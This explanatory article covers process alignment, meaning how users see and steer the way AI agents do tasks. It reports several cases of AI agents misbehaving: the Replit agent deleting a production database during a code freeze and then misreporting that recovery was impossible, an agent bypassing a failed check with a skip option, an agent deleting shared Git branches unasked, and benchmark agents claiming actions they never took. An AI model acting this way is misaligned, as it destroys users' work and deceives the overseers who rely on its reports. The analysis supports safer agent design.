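# Process alignment: how users can follow, steer and accept the way an AI system does a task

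## What process alignment is and why the method matters

Process alignment means that a user and an AI system agree on how the system will do a task, and that the user has some ability to see and change the method. The term comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Two related terms cover the rest of an exchange with an AI. Specification alignment is agreement on the result the user wants, and evaluation alignment is support that lets the user check and understand the output. AI researchers more often use "alignment" for what developers do to a model during training, whereas process alignment happens later, when people use the finished system.

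Process alignment matters most for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. Each use of a tool, such as a single search, command or message, is a tool call. Before it starts, an agent may propose a plan, which is a list or graph of steps. The agent's language model also usually writes text as it reasons towards an answer, and researchers call this text its chain of thought.

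Suppose somebody asks an agent for a cheap hotel in Lisbon. Its plan might have four steps: search two booking sites, drop hotels outside the centre, compare cancellation terms, and report back. Each search is a tool call. The agent might note in its chain of thought that the second hotel is cheaper but charges for breakfast. A user could look at the plan, the tool calls and the chain of thought to find out how the agent is working, though these may not give a true or useful picture.

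### From operations to outcomes

The framework comes from *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind about the image generators and coding assistants of 2023. The paper starts from a change in what users tell a computer. In a word processor or a drawing program, users pick operations, such as deleting a word or drawing a line. With a generative model, they describe an outcome and the system works out the operations. The idea is older than today's AI, since a query in the database language SQL also describes a result and leaves the steps to the machine, but a request in ordinary language now covers a much wider range of tasks.

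Their cycle has three steps, each with its own form of alignment. The user states an outcome, the system acts, and the user assesses the result and decides what to do next. If the result falls short, the cycle starts again.

A system can misread the outcome a user asks for. In specification alignment, the system offers its interpretation and the user corrects it until reasonably sure that it matches what they meant. The system can also correct the user, as when a coding assistant warns that it cannot write in a programming language missing from its training data.

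Process alignment belongs to the step in which the system acts. Terry and colleagues define it as the user's ability to control or influence the process that leads to the outcome, and they add that control is of little use unless the user can also observe the process. In the abstract of *Interactive Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI*, a talk on the same ideas, Terry describes it more loosely, with users verifying the process and "optionally" controlling it. On this looser reading, a user who only watches an agent work still has process alignment, provided the user accepts how the agent is doing the task.

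Evaluation alignment comes last and has two levels. A user may only need to verify that the output meets the request. The second level, understanding the output, is harder and matters more as systems come to exceed their users' expertise.

The paper's running example is a user asking a coding assistant to "Write a TODO app." For specification alignment, the assistant says it will build an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items. The user might reply that items also need due dates. For process alignment, the assistant describes which libraries (ready-made code that the program will use) and which coding style it will use. The user might object that one library has a history of security holes. Once the assistant has written the code, perhaps hundreds of lines, the user has to check whether it works. The assistant can help with comments in the code, a diagram of its structure,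 or a trial run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. A beginner will need more of this help than a professional.

Any of the three can fail even when the other two succeed. The app can do everything the user asked for and come with an excellent explanation, yet still depend on the library the user wanted to avoid. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) concludes that a model fails process alignment if users cannot steer how it reaches an answer, and that a test that scores only the answers will not detect this failure.

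### The gulf between a user and a machine

The three forms of alignment draw on an older account of why machines are hard to use. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) observed that people have goals in psychological terms, while machines have controls and states in physical terms. His simplest example is a bath. The bather cares about the water's temperature and rate of flow, but the two taps control the amounts of hot and cold water, so making the bath hotter at the same flow means turning both taps at once.

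Norman describes the mismatch as two gulfs, an image he credits to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins. The gulf of execution lies between the user's goal and the machine. To cross it, the user has to form an intention, work out a sequence of actions, and carry it out with the available controls. The gulf of evaluation runs the other way, from the machine's state to the user's judgment of whether they got what they wanted. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) illustrates the gulf of evaluation with a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the level rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to keep watching it and calculate the rate mentally. Displaying the rate would remove that work.

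Norman's own refrigerator had both problems. It had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "fresh food", but each affected both compartments. The temperature took 24 hours to settle after every adjustment, and by then he had forgotten what he had changed. He suspected that the refrigerator had a single thermostat and that the other control divided the cold air between the compartments. He thought a short description of that mechanism would probably have made the refrigerator usable, since he needed to know only what each control did, not how the compressor worked.

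Terry and colleagues argue that the gulf of execution divides in two when users can make requests to an AI in plain language instead of translating their goals into operations. Users still have to convey the outcome they want, which they call the specification gulf. Users who want to understand or change how the system works also face a process gulf, because people and AI systems reach results by different steps and represent the material differently along the way. Many image generators, for instance, start from random visual noise and gradually refine it into a picture. Painters don't work this way, so the generator has no step that corresponds to an instruction such as "sketch the figures first."

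The process gulf also affects evaluation, because seeing the steps that led to a result can help a user judge it, much as a pupil's working helps a teacher mark a sum.

Terry and colleagues doubt that anyone can close this gulf completely with present knowledge. They point out that researchers needed considerable effort to explain how a one-layer neural network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that three hours after eleven is two. But they think users can often have meaningful control without understanding the computation at that level, and the refrigerator example supports this view. A simplified account that the user can edit, which they call a surrogate process, may be enough, provided that the edits change what the system does.

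### Where "what" ends and "how" begins

The definitions are hard to apply clearly. In the to-do example, Terry and colleagues put the programming language under specification and the libraries under process. But both are technical choices about how to build the app, and a programming language is not inherently more of an outcome than a library.

Whether a choice belongs to the specification or the process depends on the user. Someone who wants an app for ticking off groceries on a phone has no preference about its programming language or libraries, so for that person both are process. A programmer who will maintain the app for years in a company that works only in JavaScript needs it written in JavaScript, and an app in another language would be the wrong product. If the company's lawyers have approved only certain libraries, those are part of the specification too. As a rough test, a choice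 was part of the specification if the user would reject the product on learning of it afterwards, and a matter of process if they would keep the product but still object to how the system made it.

Hutchins and colleagues had similarly noticed that any task can be described at many levels, from "format this paper" down to the movement of bits, and that a step at one level is a goal at the level below. Their musical example shows that the importance of the method depends on the task. For a person who only has to produce a middle C, how the sound is made is a detail, and the piano is more direct because the person just finds the key and presses it. For a person who wants to play a piece well, how the sound is made is most of the point, and the violin may be more direct because the player touches the strings and can shape vibrato and small changes in pitch.

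One could object that if users can put anything they care about into the specification, process alignment may only make up for short requests, and users should just write longer ones. This objection has some merit, since "Pay with the company account" adds only one clause to an instruction.

Users cannot foresee the choices that will come up. Long and Chilton (2026) give an invented example in *SPEAR*, a position paper that extends process alignment to agents. A user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds a suitable flight, but the company payment account has expired, so it pays with the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports that the flight is booked. Few users would have thought to rule this out in advance. Long and Chilton argue that the agent treated permission to book the flight as permission to choose how to pay for it. They therefore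 define process alignment for agents by when an agent should act, ask, defer or pause.

The example also shows why checking the result is not enough. The ticket is exactly what the user asked for, and the user would notice the substitution only by reading a card statement.

### How often a good result hides a bad method

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tried to count such cases. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop, under a written policy, while another language model plays the customer. The test credits a run mainly for ending in the right state, for example with the correct booking in the database. They ran each of three models four times on every task, then checked six more things about each run: whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly to the customer, reported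 prices and other data accurately, claimed only actions it had taken, respected the customer's stated preferences, and answered the customer's questions. Failing any one check disqualified the run.

About 27% of GPT-5's successes failed at least one check, as did 76% of Mistral-Large-3's successes on shop tasks and 78% on airline tasks. Mistral had beaten Kimi-K2-Thinking on shop tasks by 68% to 61%, but Kimi led by 27% to 16% when only successes that passed every check were counted. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never made the tool call.

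These percentages have limitations. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. People confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 of its judgements and about 94 to 95% of the 131 airline cases it had flagged, but these checks give little information about violations it missed. The all-or-nothing rule also treats a misquoted fee as seriously as a forbidden refund, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The percentages therefore don't measure harm, but they are good evidence that a success score can hide a great deal about method.

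*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned a perfect score in 58 runs of a similar test but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. One breach, found in 128 of 140 Claude runs, was writing to the customer and making a tool call in the same message. The test's protocol forbids this, but no customer would notice or mind. Because a broken rule may not matter to the user, designers can't rely on a count of broken rules to decide which parts of the method to show.

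### Reasons to care about the method

The most obvious reason the method matters is that it can have side effects. An agent asked to schedule a meeting could make room for it by moving two colleagues' appointments. The user would get the meeting, but the colleagues would be annoyed with the user.

Cost matters in much the same way. Terry and colleagues note that some models and services cost more than others, and an agent asked to transcribe an interview might send the recording to a service that bills by the minute when a free program on the user's laptop would have been good enough. They also mention the choice between computing locally and in the cloud. They do not say why a user would care, but privacy is the likely reason. Someone who wants a plain-language summary of a medical report may prefer a slightly worse summary from a program on their own machine to a better one from a company's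 servers.

How hard the result is to check also depends on the method. Suppose a freelancer asks an agent for the year's deductible expenses. If the agent gives only a total, the freelancer has to trust it or redo the sum. If the agent builds a spreadsheet with one row per receipt, the total may be the same, but the freelancer can pick ten rows, compare them with the paper receipts, and get a fair idea of whether the rest is sound.

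Sometimes users want to do part of the work themselves. In an example from Terry and colleagues, someone who asks for a to-do app may want to write some of the code in order to learn programming. An assistant that delivers the whole app at once takes away that chance to learn. People also want the result to be their own, most strongly in creative work. A man writing a speech for his sister's wedding may welcome help with the order of the stories but refuse help with the jokes, even if the AI's would be funnier, because he wants the jokes to be his.

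Users may also have to answer to other people for how a task was done. If the treasurer of a tenants' association chooses a roofer with an agent's help, members will ask which firms the agent contacted and why it dropped the cheapest. "The AI recommended this one" will not satisfy them. Programmers may likewise have to account for where their code came from. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has a setting that blocks suggestions matching publicly available code, and Terry and colleagues count this setting as a modest form of process alignment.

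It is much less certain how much these reasons matter to users. Terry and colleagues draw on earlier design research, which found that users of systems as different as medical assistants and music generators wanted more direct control. They did not study which reasons matter to which users, or how much time people would spend acting on them. Someone could say that the method matters and then never look at it. The reasons also call for different designs, since a user worried about privacy needs to make only one choice, before anything leaves the laptop, while a learner has to follow the whole task.

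### Agreeing before, during or after the work

Terry and colleagues allow for agreement on process at any of three times. The to-do assistant reaches agreement beforehand by naming its libraries before it writes any code. They say that users should be able to confirm the system's interpretation of a request before it takes actions that are expensive, dangerous or impossible to undo. They make that point about specification, but it applies equally to method, since nobody can take back a medical report once the agent has uploaded it.

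Agreement during the work suits preferences that people discover only when a real case comes up. Few users could say in advance how they want a reminder email to sound, but most can tell when a draft is too curt. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system for coordinating with other people, users adjust the tone of the agent's emails, its coordination policies and the conditions for stopping as it works. On a smaller scale, users of the image generator PromptPaint can swap one prompt for another while the picture is still forming.

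Terry and colleagues give two reasons for agreeing on the process after the system has acted. First, direct control over a model may be hard to build. In that case the system can produce a result, then derive a surrogate process from it, which the user edits before the next run. Second, the user may lack the information to choose earlier. For example, a coding assistant may offer a fast, weaker model and a slow, stronger one, and the user can tell whether the slow one is worth the wait only after seeing what the fast one produces. In both cases the agreement applies to the next attempt, so it helps when the first attempt took few resources and did no damage, but it comes too late for the colleagues whose appointments were moved.

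Terry and colleagues call for an "appropriate" level of alignment and explicitly reject the idea of settling everything in advance. Copilot, for example, displays a suggestion as the programmer types, and a programmer who dislikes it can ignore it and carry on. Discussing coding style before every suggestion would take longer than glancing at an unwanted one. Terry and colleagues give designers little guidance on finding the appropriate level beyond considering the consequences of a wrong action.

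An agreement on process can also stay in effect after the task that prompted it. Long and Chilton continue their travel example with a user who tells the agent to use the personal card this once and plans to claim the money back. On the next trip the agent proposes the same card, and the user accepts because it's convenient. After a few more trips this has become routine, and the user is regularly advancing money to an employer without ever having decided to. Long and Chilton propose that the agent reopen the question when circumstances change, in this case by telling the user that the company account is working again and offering to switch back.

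## A deleted database and the question of when an agent should ask

Long and Chilton's flight booking was hypothetical, but a real agent had already publicly exceeded its permission. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, an online platform for building apps. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people whose companies sell software by subscription. He was "vibe coding", or describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a University of Alicante blog, he wanted an app for searching a database of business contacts. He built the whole app on Replit and kept the database there too.

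### What Lemkin had ruled out and what the agent did

Lemkin's instructions covered how the agent should work as well as what it should build. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) explains as a measure to prevent any change to production systems, meaning those that real users depend on. He had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that screenshots he posted mention a further directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin had therefore settled before the work began that the agent could propose changes but only he could approve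 them.

All of this was text typed to a language model, and Lemkin had reason to doubt that the agent would follow it. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post of 18 July in which he wrote that he had gone back to Replit the day before "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he had complained earlier in the week of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". He was still fairly positive at the end of his eighth day because he liked the agent's writing and its response to his ideas, but it then deleted the production database.

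Fortune reports that the deletion removed data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, replying that it had run unauthorized commands, panicked when database queries came back empty, and broken explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. One reply read, "I destroyed months of work in seconds."

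These replies are weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database, though news reports treated them as a confession. A language model tends to write an answer that fits the question, and Lemkin's question already contained the whole accusation. People often write "I panicked" in apologies, so a model could use the phrase in an apology whatever had led to the command. "Months of work" is also odd, because Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, though the contact data may have been older than the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm the deletion itself.

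### What came back and what Replit changed

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. He believed it at first, but then recovered the data manually and came to think that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering "any database changes". The guide gave Lemkin good reason to try a rollback, although its reference to the "development environment" could have left a careful reader unsure whether this would cover a production database.

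The article on the Alicante blog credits Replit with recovering the data, while Fortune credits Lemkin. Fortune's version is probably more reliable because Lemkin spoke to its reporter.

Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to cover up the damage. This may attribute too much intent to the agent. He had complained about made-up data before the deletion, so at least some of the fabrication can't have been an attempt to hide it. An agent that fills gaps with invented records is a serious problem for its user even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

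Masad called the deletion "unacceptable". Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically and improved its rollback system. It was also working on a planning or chat-only mode, so that users could discuss what to build without risking their code. Separate databases would probably have prevented the loss however the agent interpreted its instructions. With a planning mode, users could freeze their code through a setting instead of asking the agent not to change it. Neither change would make the agent's account of its own work more accurate, although a dependable rollback makes it less harmful if the agent wrongly says that data can't be recovered.

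Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known then what he had since learned, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database instead of relying on it.

### Three different faults

In the Replit incident, the agent broke a limit the user had stated and misreported what happened. Agents can also guess wrongly about a limit that nobody stated. These three faults have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

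When an agent breaks a stated limit, more agreement beforehand does little to help. Lemkin had already told the agent several times not to change anything. He lacked a barrier outside the model, such as a database account without permission to delete. The agent must also be unable to switch the barrier off. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about its own coding agent, describes an agent whose command to release new software failed an automatic check. The agent ran the command again with an option that skips the check.

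The same article gives an example of a wrong guess. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, a branch is a separate line of work. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote branches on a server they often share with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic notes that the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

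Nobody had told this agent to leave the remote branches alone, so it broke no instruction, and the request could even be read as asking it to delete them. Its mistake was to act on one reading of a vague request without asking the user a short question first, when the wrong reading could destroy other people's work. Another user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged to somebody else.

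Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in a way the user did not intend. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake about the facts, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Unlike an agent that is unsure what the user meant, one that wrongly believes a shared branch is its own has no reason to ask.

Misreporting is a separate problem because an agent can misreport good work as well as bad. The remedy is to check its report against a record it does not write, such as the database's log or the list of commands that ran. If the Replit agent had deleted the database but accurately reported that a rollback might restore it, Lemkin would have lost much less time and worried much less.

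These problems persist in newer models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. That scope is the set of actions and resources the user has allowed for a task, explicitly or by clear implication. An agent can exceed it by ignoring an instruction or by guessing wrongly about what the instruction left open, and a developer would need to know which had happened before trying to fix the problem.

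### A rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent that asks about everything would avoid every wrong guess but save its user little work. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out a way to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Horvitz worked at Microsoft Research on LookOut, an assistant for the company's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment made from it. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with its best guess filled in.

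Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Then:

- expected utility of acting = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)
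- expected utility of asking = p × (value of asking when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of asking when the user doesn't)
- expected utility of doing nothing = p × (value of not acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of not acting when the user doesn't)

In LookOut, knowing the user's goal was nearly enough to know which action they wanted, because someone who wanted an appointment would hardly object to the calendar opening. Today's agents can know the goal and still be unsure which action the user wants. The user who asked for a clean-up of old branches certainly wanted one, but it was unclear which branches they meant and how to do it. When an agent is deciding how to do a task, p has to be the probability that the user wants this particular action, carried out in this way.

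To illustrate the rule, suppose a wanted action is worth 100, doing nothing is worth 0, and a question takes time and attention worth 5 to the user. Asking is then worth 95 if the user says yes and −5 if the user says no. Suppose also that an unwanted action is worth −900, as deleting shared work might be. If p is the agent's confidence that the user wants the action, acting is worth 100p − 900(1 − p) and asking is worth 95p − 5(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 99.4%, so the agent should act without asking only if its confidence is higher than that.

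If the unwanted action lowers utility by only 20, perhaps because the user can undo it in a minute, the threshold drops to 75%. In both cases, asking is better than doing nothing once p is above 5%. The table gives the expected utility of each option at four levels of confidence.

| Probability that the user wants the action | Act, if a mistake costs 900 | Act, if a mistake costs 20 | Ask | Do nothing |
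|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −870 | −16.4 | −2 | 0 |
| 50% | −400 | 40 | 45 | 0 |
| 95% | 50 | 94 | 90 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 99 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 0 |

At 95% confidence, the agent should tidy up something the user can easily restore, but ask before deleting something the user can't. If the agent had no way to ask and the possible loss was 900, it should go ahead at 95%, because acting beats doing nothing above 90%. Giving it a way to ask raises the average result from 50 to 90.

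With these definitions, acting is better than asking when the chance of being wrong is smaller than the loss from a question divided by the loss from a mistake. That threshold is 5/900 in the first case and 5/20 in the second. The value of the wanted action doesn't affect this threshold, because the user gets the action either way and a question only delays it. So an agent can justify skipping the question only by showing that a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm, not by pointing out how useful the action would be.

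Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to somebody concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. A larger screen lowers it, since the window covers less. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, which also lowers the threshold. Users of LookOut could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, one between doing nothing and asking and the other between asking and acting. The second method is easier to imagine in a product today, because a person may not know what number to assign to the loss of a branch but still know that they want to hear about every deletion.

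LookOut also did less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. The agent with the branches could similarly have listed the ones it thought were old, or deleted only local branches whose contents also existed on the server. If LookOut asked a question and got no answer, it waited a while and withdrew, in effect treating silence as a no, which is a sensible default for anything irreversible.

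### What the rule assumes

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. Suppose an agent is 99.5% confident that its user wants a deletion, but it is right in only 95% of such cases. Its confidence is above the threshold, so it will act, and the average result will be 50 instead of the 90 it would have got by asking. To stay above the threshold, an agent must be wrong less than once in 180 cases, and checking this takes many hundreds of similar cases. LookOut could learn from messages that its user handled every day, but hardly anybody has a comparable record of database deletions.

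The agent's estimate of the possible harm matters as well. The Replit agent mentioned empty query results in its replies. If an agent took such results to mean that a database was empty, deleting it would seem harmless, and the rule would let the agent go ahead on modest confidence. Nobody has established that this happened in Lemkin's case, but an honest factual mistake like this would carry through the calculation, and more careful arithmetic wouldn't catch it. The estimate also has to include harm to other people, which the user who answers the question may not know about either.

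The calculation also assumes that the user reads the question. Suppose that users who don't want an action approve it half the time anyway, because they click without reading. When the action is unwanted, asking then has a 50% chance of leading to the full loss of 900. With these numbers, asking is better than doing nothing only when p is above about 83%, up from 5%. The threshold for acting without asking falls from 99.4% to about 98.9%, because a question that prevents fewer unwanted actions is less worth the interruption. If users approved everything unread, a question would only add delay. The later section on Claude Code discusses whether people read what they approve.

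The calculation also treats each question separately. One question lowers the total value by only 5, but an agent that makes 200 tool calls and asks about each would lower it by 1,000, ten times the value of the wanted action in the example. Asking about all the doubtful steps at once, at the start, saves the user's attention, but many of the doubts will not have come up by then.

A deeper problem is that the rule treats Lemkin's freeze only as evidence about what he wanted, not as a prohibition. Usually that is enough, because someone who has just declared a freeze almost certainly doesn't want a deletion, so an agent following the rule would do nothing. But an agent that was confident enough that its user would welcome an exception could go ahead under the same rule. People who declare a freeze want it to hold against this kind of reasoning. The rule could reasonably count the harm of breaking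 a promise or an instruction, but the agent would still be the one estimating that harm. It seems better for the agent to obey stated limits and use Horvitz's rule for what they leave open.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI takes roughly this position in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added two principles for agents in September 2025. The first requires an agent to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. OpenAI compares the agent to a consultant with a written scope of work, who may act only where the client has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, subgoals and costs. The second principle covers side effects. An agent should prefer reversible approaches, cause little disruption, and minimize and disclose irreversible actions.

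The word "implicit" is vague enough that the agent that deleted the remote branches could have treated the request for a clean-up as implicit agreement. But OpenAI can't just remove the word, because an agent that needed explicit agreement for every step would be useless. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in details that an instruction leaves out while carefully controlling their effects on the world. For the branches, the principle on side effects gives clearer guidance than the one on scope, because it favours the reversible reading of a vague request, whatever the user's words may have implied. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also lists controlling side effects among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's errors.

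OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Several of the new examples deal with agents. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user wants a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model should propose a definite scope: a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to arrange everything. It must then stay within those limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests, which a rule based purely on expected utility would not guarantee.

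In another example, the user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family, and it should report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. A third user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking, but the model still has to stop if there is a problem with the bank details. These examples correspond fairly well to the three faults. The trip has a stated limit, the invoices have an unstated one, and the airline fee example tests whether the model admits that it failed.

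OpenAI also gives an example of when not to ask. A user has told ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask once and place the order if the user confirms. If the same user wants cupcakes for a child's class, it should place the order without a question, because the earlier instruction covered only impulse orders.

Some of the guidance is about making the method visible. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a model that helps a user compare job offers. The model may consider that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, provided that it shows this assumption and lets the user correct it. This is a small example of process alignment, and the user can check the assumption at a glance.

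According to Infobae, the new edition also gives clearer guidance on authorization and makes controlling side effects a user-level principle. OpenAI ranks its rules and instructions by authority, starting with root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, followed by the system, developer and user levels, and then guidelines. Placing side effects at the user level suggests that users can relax the default, for instance by telling an agent not to report every temporary file it deletes. That is reasonable when the files are the user's own, but the user's permission counts for less when the side effects reach colleagues, as with shared branches.

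Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new edition similar in philosophy to the old one, which he considers a solid document. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The airline example supports this criticism, since almost nobody would defend inventing a dead relative to save $150. A request to clean up old branches would be a better test, because both readings are plausible and a question about every routine clean-up would quickly annoy a programmer.

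Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* remarks that OpenAI's reorganization of the Spec around values echoes Anthropic's approach. The constitution is more direct than OpenAI's examples in leaving the method to the user, even when Claude may know a better one. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. For long autonomous tasks, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and it wants Claude to look for ways to keep working. It also asks for special caution with destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. Horvitz's arithmetic leads to the same conclusion.

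OpenAI's agent examples mostly concern how far a model may go on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's bug example concerns a user and a model who disagree about how to do a task the user has clearly requested. Either document would have covered Lemkin, who had both set limits and chosen a procedure. Both offer less to users who have expressed no view on the method, and who depend on the model to notice that there is a choice to make and judge whether to ask about it.

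Both documents describe behaviour that the companies want, and neither can guarantee it. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Under the new edition's section on human oversight, models should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Those requirements are sensible, but Lemkin's freeze was also a clear written instruction, and the agent still deleted the database. A company can train a model on its rules far more thoroughly than a user can instruct it in a chat, which should make violations rarer, but for a production database, withholding the permission to delete is still safer.

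Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under an amendment of July 2026, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A general coding agent like Replit's would ordinarily fall outside both categories.

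## Editable pseudocode in spreadsheet and data-analysis assistants

A freeze like Lemkin's only rules actions out. To correct a method, a user has to see it in a form they can read and change, and most people can't read program code. Terry and colleagues propose a surrogate process to address this, adapting the name from surrogate models, simple models that imitate a complicated one so that people can interpret it. Their main example is an Excel add-in from *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023).

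### From a request to steps and back

The add-in is for people who work with data in spreadsheets but may not know how to program. A user types a request, and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, turns it into a short Python program. The add-in runs the program and puts the result in the spreadsheet. It shows the user a numbered list of steps in plain language rather than the program itself, and the user can edit, delete or add steps. When the user submits the edited list, the add-in joins the steps into a new request. Codex writes a new program from it, and the add-in displays the steps for that program.

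The add-in writes the steps using a fixed procedure, not a language model, so the same program always produces the same steps. The procedure first identifies what each part of the program is, such as a table, a column or a piece of text, because Python uses the same square brackets to pick a column out of a table and to pick the first letter out of a word. It then finds a ready-made phrase for each operation and arranges the phrases in order.

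The steps also have to work as instructions to Codex. Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to teach users how to phrase requests, since people often know what they want but not how much detail the system needs. They replaced the programming term "string" with "text" only after checking that Codex interpreted "text" reliably. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, so the add-in adds one to each position before displaying it and subtracts one before sending it back.

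In the paper's example, a journalist called Sherry has a spreadsheet of astronauts with their total hours in space and a list of their missions. She types "calculate average mission length". Codex has to decide how to count the missions, and it writes a program that counts how often "STS" appears in the list. STS is the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, so the program misses every other kind of mission.

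| Astronaut | Hours in space | Missions | First result | Result after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Adamson | 334 | STS-28, STS-43 | 167 | 167 |
| Joseph Acaba | 3,307 | STS-119, ISS-31/32 | 3,307 | 1,653.5 |
| Buzz Aldrin | 289 | Gemini 12, Apollo 11 | (empty) | 144.5 |

Sherry notices the empty cells and looks at the steps. The first creates a column called "Mission Length". The second divides the hours by the count of "STS" in the missions column, which explains the empty cells, because the program divided Aldrin's hours by zero. She changes the second step to count the commas between missions and add one, then submits the list. Codex writes a new program, and the new column and steps convince her that the calculation is now right.

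Sherry would have noticed from the empty cells that something was wrong even without the steps, but she could have mistaken Acaba's 3,307 hours for a long stay on a space station. Joseph Allen's average is also wrong, because a typing error in the data turned one of his flights into "ST-5". The step shows all these errors at once.

The steps describe the program, not how Codex came to write it, so Sherry can see that the program counts "STS" but not why Codex chose that method. This is enough for her purposes, much as Norman needed to know only what each refrigerator control did.

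### Whether the steps helped

Liu and colleagues compared this add-in with a second version that used Codex in the same way but offered standard advice on writing requests instead of describing the program. Users had to break the task into steps themselves, say what kind of result they expected, and check that the request didn't depend on background knowledge. Twenty-four people took part, 12 with each version, and had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks.

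All participants finished all three tasks. Those who saw the steps took longer on average, about 33 minutes compared with 28, and made more requests on every task. On the third task, they averaged 4.5 requests, compared with 2.4 for the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in questionnaire scores for workload and usability.

The two groups did recover from errors differently. One task was to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and Codex sometimes wrote a program that looked for games played there. One participant saw "Host City" in the steps and knew immediately that the program should use the "Winner" column. The third task was to find houses that met three conditions, and a program might check only one or two. People with the steps were more likely to recognize this as a partial answer and build on it. Over all the tasks, they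 moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. Building up an answer takes several requests, which partly explains the higher counts.

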